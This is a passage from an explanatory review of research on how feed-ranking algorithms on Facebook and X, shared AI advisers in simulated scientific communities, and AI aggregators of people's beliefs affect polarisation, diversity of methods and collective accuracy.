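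This reading is worth taking seriously because the experiments were large, the researchers registered their analyses in advance, and three quite different changes gave similar results. Nyhan and colleagues also estimated 272 effects on particular subgroups, such as people with extreme views or low digital literacy, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the collaboration, told Iyer's outlet and others that Meta had influenced the research agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence, but he also judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

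The opposing interpretation is that the experiments tested too little to support such a broad conclusion. They changed individual feeds for three months, after participants had used ranked feeds for years. The feeds of participants' friends did not change, so an algorithm still influenced what those friends read and passed on. If the benefits of a change come from what people tell each other afterwards, an experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals will not measure most of them.

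Effects that look tiny in a survey can also add up. Affective polarisation in the US rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year. The Meta experiments could detect effects as small as roughly 0.02 to 0.03. If the two scales are comparable, a change just too small to detect could equal most of a year's rise in national polarisation.

The ranked feed that the chronological feed was compared with was also unusual. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. These changes may partly explain why the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

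These objections show what the experiments could have missed, but they aren't evidence that a large effect exists. American polarisation had been rising for about two decades before social media appeared, so it must have other causes too. The results make it unlikely that a platform could quickly change its long-standing users' attitudes by adjusting their feeds one person at a time. They are much weaker evidence about what years of ranking had already done to those users. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although they found no sign that the effect varied with how long someone had been on Facebook.

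### Switching X's algorithm on

All three Meta experiments took something away from people who were used to a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, so they didn't need X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

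This amounted to two experiments. In one, about half of the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on. In the other, about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched the algorithm off. The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with participants who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
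|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

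Among people who began on the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who left it off. Those who switched it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

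The experiment that switched the algorithm off had three times as many participants as the one that switched it on, so a lack of data can't explain why it found no clear effect. The reported p-value for the combined index implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. If switching the algorithm off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the result would have been close to −0.12.

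### How followed accounts outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. We can trace this in their data in three steps.

First, the algorithmic feed shows people different accounts from the chronological one. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some of the participants would see in each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27%. The share of conservative posts was 2.5 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

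Second, some people follow the accounts they discover through the algorithm. The researchers had data on the accounts followed at the end of the study by 556 of the participants who began on the chronological feed. Among those who had switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. The share following liberal accounts or news outlets didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

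Third, posts from these accounts also appear in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen with the algorithm off. After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of those who had never switched. Only a few hundred people ran the extension at that stage, so the exact size of this difference is uncertain.

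Suppose Ann follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day. The algorithm shows her posts from two activists who each post 20 times a day, and she follows both, which increases the number of accounts she follows by only 4%. If she then returns to the chronological feed, 40 of its 140 daily posts, or 29%, come from the activists.

If a researcher switched off the algorithm for Ann and compared her with a similar user who kept it on, the comparison would show only the effect of the current ranking, because that user has probably followed the activists too. To measure the algorithm's full effect on Ann, the researcher would need to compare her with someone who had never used it and whose feed contained nothing from the activists.

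The same problem affects comparisons of feeds. Efstratiou and colleagues compared ranked and chronological Twitter feeds built from the same follower lists, so their figures leave out any centralisation that came from earlier recommendations. In the simulations of people recommenders described above, some effects also lasted after the recommender stopped.

### Other explanations for the difference

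Gauthier and colleagues infer that people keep following the new accounts after the algorithm is switched off. Among people who were already using the algorithm, about 10% of those who spent seven weeks without it followed a conservative account, the same share as among those who kept it on. The researchers didn't directly observe anyone follow new accounts because of the experiment and then go back to the chronological feed.

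New follows probably don't explain the whole change in attitudes either. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, while some attitudes shifted by 5 to 7 points. The estimates are imprecise, and people who already followed one conservative account may have added others. But participants switched to the algorithmic feed were still reading it when they answered the survey, so its posts may have directly caused some of the change.

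Beliefs could also persist even without the newly followed accounts. Someone persuaded by a post may keep that opinion after unfollowing the account that posted it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the algorithm on for several weeks, switch it off, and then restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the participants. If only that half returned to their original attitudes, the newly followed accounts would be responsible for the persistence in the other half.

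The two groups may also have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the data to even out these differences didn't change the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a stronger wish to control what one reads.

If the mechanism is right, it helps explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since their participants also kept the friends, pages and groups they had accumulated under the ranked feed. Even so, switching Facebook's algorithm on might not have had an effect like X's, because Facebook friendships often begin offline and the two companies may want different things from their algorithms. The X results cover a single platform over one summer, and X can change its ranking at any time.

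### Moving hostile posts up or down

A browser extension can also change a feed, not just record it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which an extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This changed participants' affective polarisation, which neither the Meta experiments nor Gauthier and colleagues' own had done.

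One likely reason is that the re-ranking targeted only one kind of post. Switching on a whole algorithm shows users more posts from activists, more entertainment and less news all at once, and the effects of these changes on hostility might cancel out. Re-ranking also leaves the list of followed accounts unchanged, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking.

However, less hostility doesn't imply more accuracy. *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment* (Anderson, Byles and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that improved people's feelings about the other party relative to their own. This had no measurable effect on their intentions to share true or false news, or on the difference between the two. The live tests in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* are consistent with this result.

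### Small shifts and the accuracy of a group

The X experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm made people's beliefs more or less accurate. It mostly measured opinions, such as whether inflation should be a higher priority than healthcare, and didn't test factual knowledge. Such a test would have been worthwhile because the algorithm cut posts from news organisations in people's feeds by more than half. Removing reshares from Facebook feeds reduced political news by a similar proportion, and users' knowledge of the news fell.

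An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small for any one person but can matter a great deal to a group that relies on its average. Suppose 10,000 people independently estimate a quantity, and their guesses are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If a feed moves everyone's estimate by 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, each guess changes by 2.4.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
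|---|---|---|
| Average individual error (squared) | 400 | 406 |
| Typical error of the group's average | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Individual error rises by only 1.4%, which would be hard to detect in a survey, but the typical error of the group's average becomes twelve times as large. Averaging doesn't cancel out a push that everyone receives. If the group had started with a bias in the other direction, the same push would have made it more accurate.

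This also affects how reassuring the Meta results are. Ruling out effects of 0.12 standard deviations is quite informative about individuals but less so about the average of millions of them. Several of Nyhan and colleagues' outcomes also measure how far people lean towards their own party's position. If a feed pushed liberals and conservatives equally far apart on a factual question, those outcomes would show the change, but the average belief of an evenly divided population would not move. If it pushed everyone towards the same party's answer, the average would move, but the changes in partisan leaning could cancel out.

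## Scientists searching for a method, with and without a shared AI adviser

An AI system that advises scientists could give the same recommendation to everyone who asks, whereas the ranking algorithms on Facebook and X give each user a different feed. Scientists already use AI at every stage of research, from forming hypotheses to analysing data. If most of them follow the same advice, a field may settle on one method before anyone has tried a better one.

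The clinicians described earlier ran a similar risk, but they had only two drugs to compare. A research team makes many decisions, and just 20 yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million methods. Bad luck could mislead the clinicians about drug B, but the models below assume that a team can see exactly how well a method works. Teams in these models end up with poor methods because they stop looking too soon.

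### Landscapes and local peaks

Researchers picture the possible methods as points on a landscape. The height of each point is the method's payoff, and neighbouring methods differ in a single decision. A team that accepts only improvements climbs until any single change would make its method worse. If a better method exists elsewhere, the team is stuck on a local peak.

Simulations of this search usually use the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin described in 1987. A method consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and its payoff is the average of their contributions. Each decision's contribution is drawn at random and depends on that decision and K others.

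Suppose a team searching for a drug has to choose its screening software and the animal it tests on. N is 2 because there are two choices, and K is 1 because how well each choice works depends on the other.

| Software | Animal | Contribution of software | Contribution of animal | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Mouse | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Old | Rat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New | Mouse | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
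| New | Rat | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A team that uses the old software and mice is on a local peak. Switching only to rats lowers its payoff to 0.4, and switching only to the new software lowers it to 0.3. It would have to change both at once to reach 0.9.

If K were 0, each decision would contribute the same amount regardless of the others, so the team could find the best method by improving one decision at a time. At the other extreme, each decision's contribution depends on all the others, and each method has its own random payoff. A method is a peak if it beats all N of its neighbours, which in this case happens with probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 decisions, there are about 50,000 peaks on average.

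### Whether less connected groups find better methods

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents who searched such a landscape and copied their most successful contacts. According to *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), agents linked only to their nearest neighbours did better in the long run than agents in a complete network, who soon all copied the best early method and stopped searching elsewhere.

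Experiments with people have given mixed results. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had participants guess numbers and showed them the scores of their own and their neighbours' guesses. Group members tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. Networks with local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration.

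Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite for a problem they had expected to favour slow networks. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people did better in networks that spread information quickly. Everyone had three contacts in every network, so density was always 20% and only the arrangement of the links varied. The experiments therefore show an advantage of short paths between people but provide little evidence about density. People in the faster networks also explored more, so faster communication didn't make them stop searching early.

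Brackbill and Centola later ran data science competitions, which they describe in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020). Groups with inefficient networks did significantly better in every trial. Both their best solution and the average quality of their members' solutions were better.

In Derex and Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), groups of six tried to develop a virtual remedy for a virus, a task that required building on earlier discoveries. According to the review *Collective minds*, some groups worked together throughout, while others worked as three pairs that swapped members twice. The pairs used only 3 of the 15 possible links at any moment, but the swaps spread ideas between pairs. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports a success rate for the most complex remedies of 58% in the partially connected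 groups and zero in the fully connected ones.

This resembles clinicians who split into random groups and share their results later. Pairs that work apart are likely to find different things, and the swaps let them combine what they have found.

### Copying the best or the most common method

Barkoczi and Galesic offer an explanation for the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's simulations and Mason and Watts's experiments. They simulated 100 agents in ten different networks, with 1,000 runs for each combination of network, problem and copying rule. The hard problem had 15 decisions, and the effect of each depended on seven others (K = 7). They also raised each payoff to the eighth power, so if the best method scored 1, a method 90% as good scored 0.43 and one 70% as good scored 0.06.

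In each step, an agent looked at the methods of three or nine contacts. It considered the most successful of these methods under the best-member rule, or the most common one under the conformity rule. If that method was better than its own, the agent adopted it. Otherwise, the agent independently tried changing one decision.

Suppose an agent's method is worth 0.6, two of its contacts share a method worth 0.5, and the third has one worth 0.7. Under the best-member rule, the agent copies the third contact. Under the conformity rule, it considers the shared method, rejects it and goes on exploring.

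When agents looked at three contacts, those in efficient networks found worse methods under the best-member rule and better ones under the conformity rule. Across the ten networks, the correlation between final payoff and the longest distance between any two agents was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under the conformity rule. Several networks had the same longest distance, so these correlations are less precise than they look.

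The conformity rule delays copying. With 32,768 possible methods, 100 agents who start at random almost never share one, so they have nothing to conform to and must explore. They begin to copy once several of them have climbed to the same peak. A group that follows this rule has plenty of variety and benefits from links that spread good methods quickly. A group that copies its best member loses variety too soon, and slow links help preserve it for longer.

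On the hard problem, conformity with three contacts did better than the best-member rule in every network. On the easy problem, where K was 0, every rule eventually led to the best method, and the best-member rule did so fastest.

Mason and Watts's participants may have behaved like conformists, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared. The data science competition results would fit the same explanation if contestants mostly copied the leading entry.

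In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) point out that people can collaborate with their contacts as well as copy them. Each of the 16 agents in their simulations has a skill that lets it see certain more distant methods. An agent that copies switches to the method of its most successful contact. An agent that collaborates keeps its current method and learns which next steps its contacts' skills reveal from there.

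A line in which each agent was linked to its immediate neighbours did better than a complete network when the agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. On a hard landscape, copying raised the average payoff, but the best method anyone found was worse than if all the agents had worked alone. Groups in a highly connected network could get the benefits of both strategies by collaborating first and copying later.

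Search problems therefore also require a definition of group accuracy. An engineering team may need only one member to find a good design, whereas a sales team needs all its members to do well. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, which models how technologies build on one another, similarly finds that the ideal number of links depends on how success is measured. Adding links always raised the highest level of development, but the average payoff peaked at an intermediate number of links, and the number of different innovations fell as links increased.

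### A hundred teams with one adviser

An AI adviser can spread one team's method to all the others, even if the teams have few links to each other. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a community of 100 research teams with and without such an adviser.

Each team's method consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and K is 5 or 9. The AI can advise on ten of them, such as how to analyse data or predict a chemical's properties. It can't advise on the other ten, which might include how to work with patients. Each team has the expertise to change 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 decisions by itself.

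The teams start with random methods and form a random network in which everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of links. In each round, a team does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10% or 20%, it looks at its most successful neighbour and copies that team's whole method if this would raise its own payoff.
- Otherwise, it may ask the AI. The probability of this, the use rate, ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%.
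- If it does neither, it tries changing one decision within its expertise.

The basic AI adviser finds the best-performing team in the whole community and passes on that team's choices for the ten decisions the adviser can advise on. The team that asked adopts those choices only if they improve its overall payoff, and otherwise it has wasted a round.

The adviser can concentrate attention heavily on one team. At a use rate of 50%, with a 10% chance of copying a neighbour, in each round about 45 of the 100 teams see choices from the same leading team, about ten look at a neighbour, and the remaining 45 explore. At the highest use rate, about 79 consult the adviser and 11 explore. When another team overtakes the leader, however, the adviser immediately switches to it.

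Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and measured success by the teams' average payoff. By the end of nearly every run, all the teams shared one method, with or without the AI, so the final average is also the best team's payoff. The adviser therefore doesn't explain why the teams end up using the same method, though it can affect how soon they do and how good that method is.

To measure diversity, they counted the decisions on which two teams differed, averaged this over all pairs of teams, and added up the averages from every round. Two random methods differ on 10 of the 20 decisions on average. If the average fell steadily from 10 to 0 over 40 rounds, the total would be about 200, and if it took 30 rounds, the total would be about 150. The total therefore depends on how much the teams' methods differ and how long the differences last, but not on whether the methods are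 good.

### When the shared adviser helped

The adviser reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. Its effect on the final payoff depended mainly on how separable the problem was, meaning how far the ten decisions the AI handled could be made independently of the other ten.

Separability is the share of influences on a decision's contribution that come from the decision's own half, including the decision itself. When K is 9, each contribution has ten influences, so a separability of 0.6 means that six come from the decision's own half and four from the other.

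At 0.8 or above, the adviser could improve the final payoff, particularly at low to moderate use rates. At 0.7 or below, it made little difference at best and did harm at high use rates.

The drug example shows why the links between the halves matter. Suppose the AI can advise on software but not on animals, and the leading team uses the new software with rats. A team that uses the old software with mice asks for advice, and the AI tells it to switch to the new software. Using the new software with mice would lower the team's payoff from 0.6 to 0.3, so it rejects the advice and loses a round. If it had copied the leading team's whole method from a neighbour, its payoff would have risen to 0.9.

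Wasted rounds also hurt other teams. A team that keeps asking for unsuitable advice explores less, so its neighbours have fewer new methods to copy.

Advice is easier to use on separable problems, so many teams adopt the leader's choices early and stop looking for better ones, as agents do in a complete network when they copy the best member. The benefit of the advice therefore shrank as the use rate rose, even on highly separable problems.

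Diversity fell most on the separable problems, where the final payoff often improved. It fell less on the other problems, where the final payoff stagnated or declined. So a fall in diversity alone doesn't show that an adviser has done harm.

The adviser's effect also depended on the teams' own expertise. On average, a team that can change only 5 of the 20 decisions lacks the expertise for 7.5 of the 10 that the AI handles, compared with 2.5 for a team that can change 15. In the first tenth of the rounds, the adviser gave both kinds of community substantial gains, so a trial that stopped then would have favoured it in both. By the end, the less capable communities kept a small benefit, while the more capable ones often did worse than they would have without AI.

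Separable problems can still be hard. With K fixed at 9, full separation makes every decision depend on all the others in its half. Each half then has about 93 local peaks on average, by the formula above. Communities without AI did worse as separability increased, so some of the adviser's percentage gains on these problems may reflect a weaker comparison group. The simulations didn't include landscapes with a single peak, where communities can't get stuck on an inferior local peak.

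### Random and personalised advice

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two other versions of the adviser. One passed on the choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth of the community. The other was personalised, and recommended the single change to the ten AI-handled decisions that would most help the team that asked, given its current method.

| Adviser | Final payoff when the halves interact strongly | Final payoff when the halves are fully separable | Diversity |
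|---|---|---|---|
| Best team's choices | Little or no benefit, harm at high use rates | Gains, largest at low to moderate use rates | Lower in all settings |
| Choices from a random top team | Little or no benefit, harm at high use rates | Gains that last at higher use rates | Lower in all settings |
| Best single change for the team that asks | Substantial gains | Smaller gains, slightly below the random version | Unchanged or slightly higher at low use rates |

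Choosing at random spreads attention over ten teams, but it can't make a recommendation fit the rest of a team's method, so it helps when fit doesn't matter.

Choosing at random among the top teams may also correct a flaw in how the basic adviser picks its source. Suppose the AI-handled half of the decisions and the other half are independent and count equally. Team A scores 0.9 on the AI-handled half and 0.6 on the other, for a payoff of 0.75. Team B scores 0.75 and 0.95, for a payoff of 0.85. The basic adviser relays B's choices because B's payoff is higher, even though A made better choices on the AI-handled half. An adviser that picks at random among the top teams sometimes relays A's choices instead.

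The personalised adviser resembles a collaborator in Akçakır and colleagues' model, because it starts from the team's own position and points out the next step. Teams with different methods get different advice, which helps preserve variety. But the adviser can't move a team off a local peak when that takes more than one change, so it couldn't help the team with the old software and mice.

This limitation may explain why the personalised adviser helped less on fully separable problems, where each half has many peaks. A version that could recommend two changes at once did better. Communities also did better when their expertise lay mostly in decisions the AI couldn't handle, because they didn't duplicate its work.

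The personalised adviser also has much more information. The basic adviser only needs data on which team is doing best, whereas the personalised one uses the true payoffs of ten possible changes, including some that lead to methods nobody has tried. A version that sometimes recommended a random change by mistake did slightly worse, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

To find out how much of the benefit came from fitting the advice to the team, Fazelpour and colleagues built another adviser. Like the basic one, it passes on all ten choices from an existing team, but it picks the team whose choices would work best with the rest of the asking team's method. It substantially outperformed the basic adviser, so the fit matters. However, it has to predict the results of 99 combinations for every request, which would be demanding in real research.

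In this simulation, "personalised" means tailored to a team's problem. The personalised feeds in the five-ranking experiment were tailored to readers' politics, and they did poorly on accuracy. Fazelpour and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general endorsement of personalisation. The simulated teams have no beliefs that could be wrong, so the adviser can't flatter them or strengthen a bias.

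### What the results depend on

Teams in the simulation immediately see whether a change would improve their method, so bad advice wastes only one round. Real scientists are most likely to ask for help with decisions they can't judge well. A flawed analysis method may look successful for years and mislead other teams before anyone notices. The assumption of immediate feedback therefore probably makes all the advisers look safer than they would be in practice.

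The copying rule could matter just as much. The teams copy their most successful neighbour, and the basic adviser copies the most successful team of all. Barkoczi and Galesic found that efficient networks did worse on hard problems under that rule. A language model trained on published papers might recommend common methods more often than the best ones, and the simulation doesn't cover such an adviser. Conformity, which means copying the most common choice, worked well when agents checked only three contacts and fell back on their own exploration. We can't assume it would work as well if everyone consulted the same summary of the whole field.

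A team's payoff also doesn't depend on what other teams do. In real science, the first team to make a discovery gets most of the credit, which gives others a reason to try something different. But quick gains from AI could tempt each team to use it more than is good for the community. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest studying this conflict, as well as what happens when only some teams have access to the AI.

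Akçakır and colleagues recommend limiting how often scientists consult a shared adviser, for example with a budget of queries, and keeping several different AI systems in use. Their results also suggest that it might help to explore first and turn to the shared adviser later, unless a deadline makes speed more important than quality. The basic adviser was most useful early in a run, but copying also removed the most variety then. The simulation kept the rate of adviser use constant, so it didn't test whether delaying use helps.

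### Whether AI is already narrowing science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), whose argument Fazelpour and colleagues set out to model, warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth". Scientists may believe they are considering every possible approach when they are only considering those that suit their AI tools. This can happen even if they never consciously defer to the AI, because a tool that searches the literature or ranks results can leave out options without their noticing.

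Fazelpour and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Hao and colleagues among the works that raise concerns about lost diversity. Their own simulation can show how diversity might narrow, but not whether it has narrowed or by how much.

Publication data could show whether papers that use AI cover fewer topics than papers that don't. Any difference would be hard to attribute to AI, because scientists may adopt it when they already work on topics with plenty of data. Following the same teams before and after they gain access to AI would be more informative, especially if some teams gained it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their choice of topics.

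Studies also need to measure diversity of topics and diversity of methods separately, because AI could let a small laboratory enter a new field while leading it to analyse its data the same way as everyone else. The simulation covers only methods, and its largest losses of diversity came with better results. A study that found narrowing would therefore also need to measure how well the surviving methods work, preferably several years later, since the harm in the simulation often appeared only after an early gain.

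## One AI system that learns from everyone and answers everyone

The AI adviser in the simulated research community had data on how well each team's method worked. An AI system that answers factual questions often has only what people have written, some of which they wrote after reading the system's earlier answers. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI aggregator of this kind to the averaging rule and calculates where the group's beliefs end up.

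### People and an AI averaging each other

Everyone starts with a private estimate of the same quantity. The estimates are independent, equally good and right on average, and no further evidence arrives. From then on, people and the AI keep averaging each other's views:

person's new belief = (1 − β) × (weighted average of the beliefs they see) + β × (AI's answer)

AI's new answer = ρ × (AI's previous answer) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of everyone's beliefs)

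The result depends on five things:

- Reliance, β, is the weight a person gives to the AI. It lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person.
- The training weights, α, are the weights the AI gives to different people's beliefs, and they add up to one. Some people count for more because they post more or attract more reactions, or because the company reweights its data.
- The speed of updating depends on ρ. With ρ at 0.9, the AI keeps 90% of its previous answer each round, so it changes slowly. With ρ at 0.1, it closely follows what people currently believe.
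- Homophily, h, is how many times likelier a link is between two members of the same group than between members of different groups.
- Relative group size, π, is the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority.

The AI has no information of its own. Its first answer is the weighted average of everyone's starting estimates.

The learning gap is the distance between the belief the group finally settles on and the simple average of all the private estimates. It is zero if the group has pooled its information perfectly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the final belief is

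(α + zT) p(0) / (1 + the sum of z), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹

Here p(0) is the list of starting beliefs, T is the table of attention, I is the identity matrix, and B is a table whose diagonal lists each person's reliance, with zeros elsewhere. The inverse adds up every route a belief can take from person to person before the AI learns it.

### A majority and a minority

Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority and homophily is 5. Someone in the majority has ten times as many contacts in the majority as in the minority, so they give 10/11 of their attention to the majority and 1/11 to the minority. Someone in the minority gives 5/7 of their attention to the minority and 2/7 to the majority.

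Without an AI, the majority's influence multiplied by 1/11 must equal the minority's influence multiplied by 2/7. The majority therefore has 22/29 of the influence, or 75.9%, although it makes up only 66.7% of the population.

We now add an AI with ρ = 0.5, and everyone gives it 30% of the weight. The table applies the formula to a case where the majority's first estimates average 60 and the minority's average 90.

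| | Majority's influence | Final belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pooling | 66.7% | 70.0 | 0 |
| No AI | 75.9% | 67.2 | 2.8 |
| AI with 90% of training weight on the majority | 84.1% | 64.8 | 5.2 |
| AI with training weight in proportion to group size | 70.5% | 68.8 | 1.2 |

An AI that learns mostly from the majority nearly doubles the gap, while one with proportionate weights more than halves it.

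When both groups rely on the AI equally, the majority's influence is a mixture of its training weight and the influence it would have had without the AI. In this example, 58% of the mixture comes from the training weight and 42% from the network. The AI helps if the majority's training weight is between about 44% and 76%, and the gap disappears at about 60%. The best training weight is below the majority's share of the population because it has to offset the network's tilt towards the majority. Even if everyone gave the AI only 5% of the weight, the training weight would still make up 16% of the mixture.

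Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, with equal reliance, an AI always makes things worse if the majority's training weight is above π²/(π² + 1), which is 80% here. Above that threshold, more homophily always widens the gap. If homophily rose from 5 to 10 in the example, an AI with 90% of its training weight on the majority would give the majority 86.4% of the influence.

### Why slow updating is safer

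A slow AI mostly repeats its first answer, which it formed before anyone had talked. That answer works like the result of a poll taken before a discussion, and people gradually move towards it. In the example, the training weight makes up 49% of the mixture when the AI updates almost instantly, 83% when ρ is 0.9 and 98% when ρ is 0.99. As ρ approaches 1, the network stops mattering and proportionate training weights close the gap.

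A fast AI instead learns from beliefs that conversation has already tilted towards the majority, then passes the tilt back to everyone. The paper's main theorem concerns whether one set of training weights can improve learning for every level of homophily in a range and every combination of reliance in the two groups. Acemoglu and colleagues find a threshold for ρ below which essentially no training weights do this and above which some do. The theorem covers ranges in which homophily can exceed 20 times the ratio of the group sizes, and the proof puts the threshold at 0.5 or higher.

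Fast updating causes the failure only when the groups rely on the AI unequally. If they rely on it equally, proportionate training weights improve learning at any updating speed. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the majority gives the AI 5% of the weight and the minority gives it 60%. With proportionate training weights and ρ = 0.5, the majority's influence rises to 77.4%, which is worse than having no AI. People in the minority keep adopting answers that come largely from the majority, while people in the majority barely use the AI and so learn little from the minority. If ρ is 0.9, the majority's influence falls to 72.4% and the AI helps again.

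When homophily is high, there may be no single training weight that lets the AI help under every pattern of reliance. For example, suppose homophily is 50 and ρ is 0.5. If the majority hardly uses the AI, the majority's training weight has to be below about 11% for the AI to help. If the majority relies on the AI almost completely and the minority hardly uses it, that weight has to be above about 91%.

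For any homophily between 5 and 50, the threshold calculated from the proof's formulas is about 0.984. The AI could then move at most 1.6% of the way towards people's current beliefs each round. We can't translate this into a retraining schedule, because the model doesn't specify how long a round lasts.

The theorem's standard is demanding, however, because the training weights must work across a wide range of cases. At a homophily of 50, people in the majority give 99% of their attention to their own group, and reliance can be anything from almost nothing to almost total. A company that knew roughly how much each group used its system could rule out many of these cases. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the network and the pattern of reliance are known, some range of weights always improves learning. The theorem about unknown cases therefore shows the risk of choosing weights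 without that knowledge.

### Giving the minority extra weight

A company might try to correct the majority's dominance by training its AI mostly on the minority. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when everyone relies on the AI equally and little enough, this helps only at intermediate levels of homophily. In the table's example, the majority is still twice the size of the minority but gets only 40% of the training weight. Everyone gives the AI 10% of the weight, and ρ is 0.5.

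| Homophily | Majority's influence without AI | Majority's influence with AI | Distance from 66.7% without AI | Distance from 66.7% with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68.0% | 63.1% | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 75.9% | 65.6% | 9.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 20 | 78.8% | 58.3% | 12.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 50 | 79.5% | 51.1% | 12.9 points | 15.6 points |

When the groups mix freely, there is little dominance to correct, so the extra weight overcorrects. When they rarely talk to each other, the AI becomes the main channel between them, and its training weights largely determine the outcome. The same AI can therefore correct dominance on one platform and do harm on another, or become harmful if a people recommender changes how much the groups mix.

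### Several specialised systems or one general one

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones. Their model now has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Each local aggregator learns about one topic from the group that knows it, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Newspapers, professional bodies and specialised AI systems could be local aggregators.

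On each topic, the informed group starts with a belief of 1, the right answer, and the uninformed group starts at 0. The learning gap is therefore the uninformed group's share of the influence. The table uses the earlier network with ρ = 0.5. Everyone gives the global system 30% of the weight. With local systems, each group gives 30% to the system for its own topic and 10% to the other.

| System | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic |
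|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Global, 90% of training weight on the majority | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Global, proportionate training weight | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Global, 10% of training weight on the majority | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Two local systems | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The local systems do better than no AI on both topics, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this always holds in their model. They also prove that replacing local systems with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global system uses the same training weights for both topics, so the majority gains the same influence on both. The global system's two gaps always add up to 1, while the local systems' gaps add up to less than 1, so a global system can't match the local ones on both topics.

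This result depends on the global system being unable to tell who knows what. A system that gave doctors more weight on medicine and farmers more weight on soil would have different training weights for each topic, and the proof wouldn't apply. The result also depends on people with no information starting at zero, which others average in as if it were evidence. If uninformed people could say "I don't know" and adopt the first view that reached them, they wouldn't dilute the informed group's belief in this way. The argument for local systems is therefore strongest when a global system can't recognise expertise and people without expertise still sound as though they have an opinion.

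### What the learning gap measures

If the private estimates were independent and right on average, the division of influence between two large groups would hardly matter. Suppose 2,000 people in the majority and 1,000 in the minority make guesses with a standard deviation of 20. The two groups' averages will usually differ by less than 1, so moving 17 percentage points of influence from one group to the other will usually change the result by less than 0.2.

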